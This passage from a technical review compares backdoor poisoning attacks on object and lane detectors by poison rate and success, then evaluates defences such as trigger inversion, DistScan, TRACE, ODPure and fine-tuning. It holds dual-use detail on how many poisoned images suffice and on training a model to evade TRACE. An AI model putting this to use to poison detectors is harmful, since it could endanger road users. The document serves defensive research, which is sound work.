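| LaneATT | 24.6 | 25.4 | 21.3 | 22.4 |
| UltraFast | 15.8 | 20.8 | 30.3 | 23.3 |
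| PolyLaneNet | 23.4 | 24.6 | 21.5 | 21.3 |
| Average | 21.5 | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.5 |

With 100 poisoned images, the scaling attack and the false-annotation attack turned the predictions by about the same amount on average. Scaling did better on SCNN and UltraFast and worse on the other two models. Increasing the number of falsely annotated images from 20 to 100 added only about two degrees, so 20 images already gave most of the effect. Han and colleagues did not vary the number of poisoned images for the scaling attack.

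The angles aren't success rates, and the two attacks aim for different errors. One moves a lane boundary to a false position, and the other teaches the network to follow a bend in the opposite direction. A larger angle may therefore just mean that the attacker aimed for a larger error. Each test also used only 50 images with the trigger.

A more basic problem is that the network trains on false labels in both attacks, so the comparison can't show whether attacks with correct labels need more poisoned images. It shows only that hiding false labels inside a larger picture puts the attacker at little or no disadvantage.

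The same applies to *TransCAB*, which altered 20 photographs. Chan and colleagues altered 20% of their images, over 140 times the share in *TransCAB*, yet their attack was less successful. The published rates are therefore a poor guide to the minimum number of poisoned images an attack needs. Both attacks train the network on visible people without boxes, so the difference must come from the trigger, the choice of photographs and the test.

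### Comparing like with like

The next table gives the results that come closest to answering the question. The rows with correct annotations are from Cheng and colleagues. Those with changed annotations are from Chan and colleagues, except for the DETR figure, which is for a plain patch that Liu and colleagues used as a baseline. The rows marked "scaling" are from *TransCAB*. The image counts for COCO assume 118,000 training images.

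| Goal | Annotations | Detector | Dataset | Poison rate | Images | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disappearance | Correct | YOLOv3 | COCO | 5% | 5,900 | 92.6% |
| Disappearance | Correct | YOLOv3 | COCO | 20% | 23,600 | 91.9% |
| Disappearance | Changed | YOLOv3 | COCO | 20% | 23,600 | 57.4% |
| Disappearance | Correct | Faster R-CNN | COCO | 100% | 118,000 | 77.0% |
| Disappearance | Changed | Faster R-CNN | COCO | 20% | 23,600 | 80.0% |
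| Disappearance | Correct | DETR | COCO | 100% | 118,000 | 50.7% |
| Disappearance | Changed | DETR | COCO | 70% | 82,600 | 96.7% |
| Disappearance | Scaling | YOLOv4 | VOC | 0.14% | 20 | 59% to 94% |
| Generation | Correct | YOLOv3 | COCO | 0.16% | 190 | 99.1% |
| Generation | Changed | YOLOv3 | COCO | 10% | 11,800 | 95.8% |
| Generation | Correct | Faster R-CNN | COCO | 0.16% | 190 | 91.9% |
| Generation | Changed | Faster R-CNN | COCO | 10% | 11,800 | 95.4% |
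| Misclassification | Changed | YOLOv3 | COCO | 30% | 35,400 | 59.4% |
| Misclassification | Changed | Faster R-CNN | COCO | 30% | 35,400 | 62.8% |
| Misclassification | Scaling | Faster R-CNN | VOC | 0.14% | 20 | about 93% |

Among disappearance attacks on YOLOv3, the clean-annotation attack did much better than the label-changing one with the same number of poisoned images. Differences between the tests partly explain this. Cheng and colleagues placed triggers only on large objects that the detector had already found. Chan and colleagues apparently calculated their success rate over all the people in the test images, including those the detector never finds, who therefore can't disappear. Their patches also had to overcome what the model had learned from thousands of people with correct boxes in the unaltered images. Still, these results don't suggest that keeping the annotations correct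 forces an attacker to poison more images for a YOLO model.

On Faster R-CNN and DETR, however, the evidence suggests that attacks with correct annotations may need more poisoned images. With changed annotations in a fifth of the training images, Faster R-CNN missed 80% of people with triggers. Background patches removed 77% of objects in an easier test with every image altered, the only rate that Cheng and colleagues report for this detector. On DETR, Liu and colleagues used fewer images than Cheng and colleagues and had almost twice the success, but their attacker also controlled the training and placed the patch where it had been in the training images. Measuring the difference on these two detectors would require results for background patches at lower poisoning rates. The 2026 re-test doesn't settle the question, because it didn't use equal amounts of poison for the attacks.

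**Generation.** The clean-annotation attack succeeded about as often as Chan and colleagues' label-changing attack, with a sixtieth of the poisoned images. But it targeted hair dryers, while theirs targeted people, and nobody has tried the label-changing attack with only 190 images. That attack may need far fewer than 11,800, because an added box gives the network a direct example of the desired mistake. The results show that a generation attack with correct annotations can work with very few poisoned images when the target class is rare, but not that it needs fewer than an attack with false boxes.

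### The ceiling set by the target class

The attacker also could not have used more than 190 images, because COCO has no other images of hair dryers. An attacker who can add false boxes has no such limit. When Chan and colleagues changed their target from people to sheep, a much rarer class, they still altered 10% of the images, and the generation attack succeeded 98.7% of the time.

Classifiers have the same limit. Each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 makes up a tenth of the images, so a clean-label attack on one class has a poison rate of at most 10%. In Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the limit is 0.5%. A low poison rate in a clean-label experiment may therefore reflect the size of the class rather than the strength of the attack.

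The ceiling can also limit an attack that changes labels. Chan and colleagues make one class disappear by deleting its boxes, so they need images that contain that class. For sheep, they could alter only 1% of the images, and the attack succeeded 37.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for people, where they altered 20%. Background patches avoid this problem because they fit into almost any picture with some space outside the boxes and hide objects of every class, so rare classes need no extra poisoned images.

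### Misclassification has only one side of the comparison

The ceiling applies to misclassification too. No experiment on a camera-based detector gives a poisoning rate for this attack when the labels stay correct after resizing. The nearest results are Parsons and Li's laser-scan attack and the classifier attacks of Dao and colleagues. The laser-scan attack used a poisoning rate of 0.5%, but how much the poisoning contributed is unknown. The classifier attacks rely on optimised images.

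Even when an attack changes labels, the number of poisoned images it needs depends on what counts as success. Dunnett and colleagues tested Chan's misclassification attack on traffic signs, poisoning up to 100% of the images. Moderate rates were enough to make the detector predict the attacker's class. Making it also stop predicting the true class worked only on DINO and YOLOv5, and only when more than half of the images were poisoned. Faster R-CNN and FCOS still predicted the true class alongside the false one for some signs, even when the attacker had altered every available image.

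## What can a dataset owner or model user detect or undo?

Checking the annotations against the images can't expose a clean-annotation attack, so a defender has to examine the images themselves, the trained detector, or the detector's behavior in use. Researchers have built tools for the last two, but have tested them almost entirely on attacks that change labels or the training process.

### Searching the training images for a repeated patch

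The trigger remains visible in the poisoned images. At a poison rate of 5%, the disappearance attack pastes 29,500 copies of one patch into unrelated photographs. Opaque copies are identical apart from compression, and street scenes from different cities should not contain the same square of noise, so software could cut each image into small windows and look for windows that recur across images.

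Blending makes such a search harder. A patch with opacity α turns a background pixel x into (1 − α)x + αT, where T is the trigger's pixel, so each copy takes on some of the picture behind it. If brightness varies by σ_T within the trigger and by σ_x within the background, the expected correlation between two copies in unrelated places is

ρ = α²σ_T² / (α²σ_T² + (1 − α)²σ_x²)

For an opaque patch, ρ is 1. At 50% opacity, the faintest setting that Cheng and colleagues tested, ρ falls to 0.5 where the trigger and the background have equal contrast. It stays close to 1 on a plain wall or a clear sky, so a search could start with smooth backgrounds. If the patches varied randomly in size, the software would have to compare windows at many scales. If the trigger were a copyright mark, thousands of innocent photographs might carry the same one.

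The generation attack should be easier to expose because the trigger is at the centre of every object in the target class. An owner could cut a small square from the centre of each hair dryer's box, without resizing it, and average the squares. Suppose the pixels at a given position vary by 60 brightness levels between hair dryers. A half-transparent trigger halves this variation, and averaging one square from each of the 190 poisoned images reduces it further, to 0.5 × 60 / √190, or about 2 levels. Two parts of the trigger that differ by 100 levels would still differ by 50 in the average, so the pattern would be obvious.

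Even inspecting images by eye reveals the poisoning if the reviewer goes class by class, because the first hair dryer they check will have a patch on it. A random sample of 100 COCO images has only a 15% chance of including any of the 190 poisoned ones.

We inferred these checks from how the attacks work. We know of no published method that searches a detection dataset for a recurring patch. Abbasi and colleagues describe dataset sanitisation, including filters on a network's internal activations, as effective against many label-changing and patch attacks. But Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* that defences built for classifiers assume one label per image. A filter that looks for unusual examples within a class would miss a patch on a wall, which belongs to no class. It would also miss the hair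 dryers if they all carry the patch, because none of them would be unusual.

### Reconstructing the trigger from the trained detector

After training, an owner can try to recover the trigger from the detector. *BEAGLE* (2023), a study of backdoor forensics, describes the usual technique, called trigger inversion. Starting from a few clean images, software searches for one small change that makes the model give the same chosen answer on all of them. A common form of the search is

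minimise Σ L(f((1 − m)·x + m·t), y) + σ × |m|

Here x is a clean image, t is the pattern, y is the chosen class, and L is the model's loss for that class. The mask m sets where and how strongly the pattern covers the image, and |m| is the mask's size. The software gradually raises σ to favour smaller triggers. A small patch that makes the model mistake every pedestrian for a car reveals a backdoor, because a clean model would need a large change to make the same mistake.

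The search is much larger for object detectors. COCO's 80 classes give 6,320 ordered pairs of a victim class and a target class, before counting attacks that make objects disappear or create phantom ones. The best-known tool for detectors is ODSCAN, from 2024. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US government research programme on backdoors, ODSCAN starts with a preprocessing phase, reconstructs a trigger for each victim-target pair within a polygon-shaped region, then classifies the model as clean or backdoored. It takes a few hundred seconds per model. The report describes its accuracy as high in an evaluation on 594 models from the programme's competitions, 290 of them backdoored.

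An image contains many boxes, some more vulnerable to a candidate trigger than others. Django (2023) gives priority to the most vulnerable boxes by using Gaussian weights that it updates during the search (Zhang 2024, *Towards Robust Object Detection*).

ODSCAN narrows its search by assuming that a local patch turns one class into another, and it models the patch as a single colour. Wang and colleagues tested it on 216 backdoored models whose triggers disrupted the whole scene, and it classified all of them as clean. These attacks didn't target a specific pair of classes, and a single colour can't imitate a patterned trigger such as a chessboard. Raising the number of search steps from 30 to 100 didn't help.

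We know of no test of ODSCAN or Django on a clean-annotation attack. Trigger inversion examines the model's responses, so correct labels shouldn't hinder it. It should work well against the generation attack, in which a local patch produces one target class. It suits the disappearance attack less well, because every class is a victim and the only target is "background", but searching one class at a time might still find the patch. In both attacks, the multi-coloured noise patch could defeat ODSCAN's single-colour search.

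### Counting the detector's raw predictions

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published a method called DistScan that doesn't look for a trigger at all. A detector usually predicts several overlapping boxes for one object, and a final step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the most confident box and deletes the duplicates. DistScan examines the predictions before this step. It runs the detector on clean images, discards predictions with a confidence below 0.0005, and calculates each class's share P of the rest. A clean detector's shares should be close to the shares R in the training annotations, because training teaches the network how common each class is. DistScan measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

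JS = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ R ln(R/M), where M = (P + R)/2

The sums run over the classes. The divergence is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and about 0.69 when they have no class in common. If the divergence exceeds a threshold, DistScan reports a backdoor.

DistScan told backdoored models from clean ones with an average accuracy of 97% on 288 models, a quarter of them clean. Wang and colleagues then tested 18 more settings, including Chan's generation, misclassification and disappearance attacks. In those settings, DistScan's average AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

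The 97% is probably optimistic, because Wang and colleagues set each threshold to give the best accuracy on the models they were testing. They also kept only backdoors strong enough to reduce mAP below 5 on images with triggers. Accuracy is also sensitive to the method's settings. For Faster R-CNN on COCO, raising the confidence cut-off from 0.0005 to 0.001 reduced it from 95% to 68%.

None of these was a clean-annotation attack in the sense used here. Two came from *Detector Collapse*, which changes the training loss but not the labels. DistScan detected both, so a backdoor can shift the class shares without false labels. But those attacks disrupt detection across the whole scene, while a patch on a hair dryer affects one rare class. Hair dryers make up about 0.02% of COCO's objects, so even if a poisoned YOLO model stopped predicting them on clean images, the divergence would rise by only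 about 0.0001. The background patches favour no class, so they might not change the shares either. DistScan therefore seems likely to miss both attacks, but nobody has tested it on either.

### Comparing the two stages of a detector

Zhang's method, module-inconsistency analysis, applies only to two-stage detectors. For each proposed region i, it compares the first stage's score r_i with the second stage's score p_i:

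s_i = |r_i − p_i|

The method averages the differences between a detector's two stages, ignoring small ones. A backdoor that mainly affects one stage should make the two disagree more than usual. In tests on four detectors, the average was between 0.46 and 0.55 for clean models and between 0.61 and 0.72 for backdoored ones, so a threshold of 0.58 separated them.

This test has limited use because the algorithm needs images that contain the trigger, and a defender who had them would already know the trigger. Zhang tested the algorithm only on Luo and colleagues' disappearance attack, which changes labels. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, the method averaged 68.5% accuracy on Faster R-CNN, while DistScan averaged 95.8%.

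The method would probably do worse on background patches, because these lowered the first stage's score in Cheng and colleagues' heat maps. If a patch lowers a pedestrian's first-stage score from 0.9 to 0.2 and the second stage gives 0.1, the detector misses the pedestrian, but the stages differ by only 0.1. With a backdoor confined to the second stage, they would differ by 0.8.

### Testing images when the detector is in use

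A user who can't inspect the model can still check each image sent to it. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, a method that, unlike ODSCAN and Django, needs neither the model's weights nor its training data. It relies on two signs that a trigger is present.

A detector's confidence in a phantom object stays unusually steady when the background changes, because the trigger produces the object without help from its surroundings. Confidence in a real car on a road varies more because the car loses some of its supporting context. TRACE measures this variation for each detected object by faintly blending 30 other backgrounds into the image. Confidence in real stop signs also stays steady because they all look alike, so TRACE compares steady objects with reference pictures of their class and treats those that match as real.

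A vanished object has no confidence score to measure, so TRACE pastes a stop sign at many positions in the image. The detector normally finds the sign at every position. Its confidence in the sign drops sharply near a disappearance trigger but recovers when the sign covers the trigger, which may also make the hidden object reappear.

Zhang and colleagues tested TRACE on seven attacks. The table gives its AUROC on COCO for Chan's generation and disappearance attacks. AUROC here measures how well TRACE separates images with a trigger from clean ones.

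| Detector | Generation | Disappearance |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| DETR | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Detector Cleanse, an earlier method by Chan and colleagues, scored between 0.54 and 0.69 on the same six tests. TRACE gives a useful warning, but at an AUROC of 0.8 it would either miss many triggers or raise many false alarms. With the recommended settings, it also runs the detector about 80 times per image, which is impractical for every frame of live video.

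Zhang and colleagues cite Cheng and colleagues' attack but did not test TRACE on it. The background test should still work for phantom hair dryers, because the poisoned detector responds to the patch on walls and in street scenes where no hair dryer belongs. The stop-sign test is harder to predict. Background patches suppress every class, which should include stop signs, but training probably limits the suppression to the area around each patch, so a sign beside the trigger may be unaffected. TRACE could then detect the attack only if the hidden object reappeared when the sign covered the patch.

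An attacker who knows about TRACE can weaken it by training the model to behave consistently in both tests. For disappearance attacks, one such model reduced TRACE's AUROC to 0.58, little better than guessing, while the attack still succeeded 75% of the time. That rate is dangerous, although Zhang and colleagues emphasise the success that the attacker gives up. However, evading TRACE this way requires changing the training loss, which a supplier of images can't do.

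### Cleaning images when the detector is in use

*ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, September 2026) instead damages the trigger and keeps using the image. It makes 45 copies of each image with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, at three strengths. An image generator restores the detail in each copy, and the detector processes all of them. ODPure groups matching boxes of the same class, drops groups with fewer than about ten boxes, and keeps the most confident box from each remaining group. This removes phantom objects that appear in only a few copies and restores a pedestrian the trigger had hidden if the detector finds that person in about ten or more.

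The attacks followed Chan and colleagues, so the attacks changed labels. Their success rates ranged from 50% to almost 100% before cleaning. The table gives the success rates after cleaning, across YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN on COCO and PASCAL VOC.

| Trigger | Generation | Disappearance | Misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 0% | 19% to 28% | 2% to 17% |
| Picture of a Poké Ball | 7% to 29% | 18% to 35% | 20% to 46% |
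| White square | 37% to 57% | 24% to 56% | 53% to 73% |

ODPure works well against the chessboard trigger but much less well against the plain white square, which has little fine detail for blur or noise to destroy. Zeng and colleagues write that it reduces the success of white-square attacks by over 60%, but their detailed results show reductions of 22% to 56%. Accuracy on ordinary objects mostly held steady or improved slightly, because restoration also repairs flaws in the original images.

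The restoration step is essential to the method. Without it, the chessboard disappearance attack on YOLOv5 succeeded 94.5% of the time on COCO, compared with 25.4% under the full method. Dunnett and colleagues found no level of JPEG compression that greatly weakened their own backdoors without badly reducing mAP.

ODPure acts on the picture, so it should also work against triggers that a detector learned from correct labels. How well it works probably depends on the trigger's pattern. Blur would damage the thin lines of a copyright mark, as it would the edges of the chessboard. The noise patch has larger areas of colour, so it might survive more often. Both predictions are untested.

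ODPure takes about 15 seconds per image on one graphics card, which is too slow for a car. Zeng and colleagues suggest using it to clean datasets, which would take about 20 days for COCO's training images. Cleaning might not stop a backdoor. Half-transparent patches worked almost as well as opaque ones, so a patch that survived faintly in every poisoned image could still teach the detector the association.

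### Does further training remove the backdoor?

The most obvious repair is fine-tuning, or training the finished detector further on clean images. Cheng and colleagues tried this with 21,000 images from PASCAL VOC and COCO's validation set. The generation attack still succeeded almost 100% of the time, and the disappearance attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

The backdoor largely survived because no clean image contains the trigger. In the invented detector from the earlier sections, the trigger lowers a pedestrian's logit by 5, and nothing in the new training pushes that number back towards zero. Fine-tuning may still disturb the backdoor by changing weights that the detector also uses for ordinary objects, but 21,000 images evidently had little effect.

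In 2026, Dunnett and colleagues tested fine-tuning on backdoors that they had planted by changing the training loss. They used 50 or 100 clean traffic-sign images and repeated each test ten times with different images. They also tried fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. Before fine-tuning, between 84% and 98% of the signs with triggers disappeared. Afterwards, more than 40% still disappeared in most cases, so the backdoors were weaker but still dangerous. The attacks, datasets and amounts of clean data differ too much to tell whether clean-annotation backdoors are harder to remove.

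Zhang proposed a stronger repair for two-stage detectors, which resets the weights of the stage that seems to contain the backdoor and then fine-tunes the whole detector. For Faster R-CNN under Luo's attack, mAP on images with triggers rose from 8.8 to 14.9 with fine-tuning alone and to 28.5 with the reset. But all four repaired detectors have exactly the same accuracy scores on clean images as on images with triggers, which is suspicious because covering part of each object should change at least some scores. The repair also lowered clean mAP by 5 to 8 points, although the paper's summary reports a loss below 4%. If background patches affect both stages, as the heat maps suggest they might, resetting one would leave part of the backdoor in place.

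A defender who has found the trigger could do better by adding the examples the poisoned dataset lacks. To undo a disappearance backdoor, they would paste the patch on pedestrians and keep their boxes. In the invented detector, a pedestrian with the trigger has a confidence of 0.12, which gives a loss of −ln 0.12, or about 2.1, so training would strongly correct the response. To undo a generation backdoor, they would paste the patch on empty walls and add no boxes. Both methods should work given the loss functions, but nobody has reported trying them on these attacks.

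### Checks for images from a third party

The best-supported test is one that Cheng and colleagues used to measure their own attack. An owner can collect every mark that recurs in a supplier's photographs, including logos, stickers and date stamps, and paste each one on objects that the trained detector finds and on empty background. The owner then counts how many objects the detector now misses and how many it reports where there are none, and repeats the test on a detector trained without that supplier's images. The difference between the two detectors should be easy to see, since even DETR, the most resistant detector in the original experiments, missed about half of the objects when poisoned and almost none when clean. The owner should try several sizes of each mark, because a backdoor trained at one size can respond poorly to another.

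This test can find only triggers that the owner thinks to try, so it depends on a careful search of the images. Reviewers should sample by class, starting with the rarest, and view the images at the size the network receives in case shrinking them reveals different content. Measuring accuracy for each class on images from an independent source may also show that the detector has stopped recognising ordinary objects in a class, such as hair dryers.

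Using several suppliers limits what any one of them can do. If a supplier provides a tenth of the training set and poisons 10% of its photographs, the overall poison rate is 1%. On COCO, background patches were less than half as effective at that rate as at 10%. For a rare class, pictures from a second supplier give the network examples without the patch.

If the test reveals a trigger, the safest response is to remove that supplier's photographs and retrain from weights that were never trained on them. Fine-tuning the poisoned detector on clean images does not reliably remove the backdoor.
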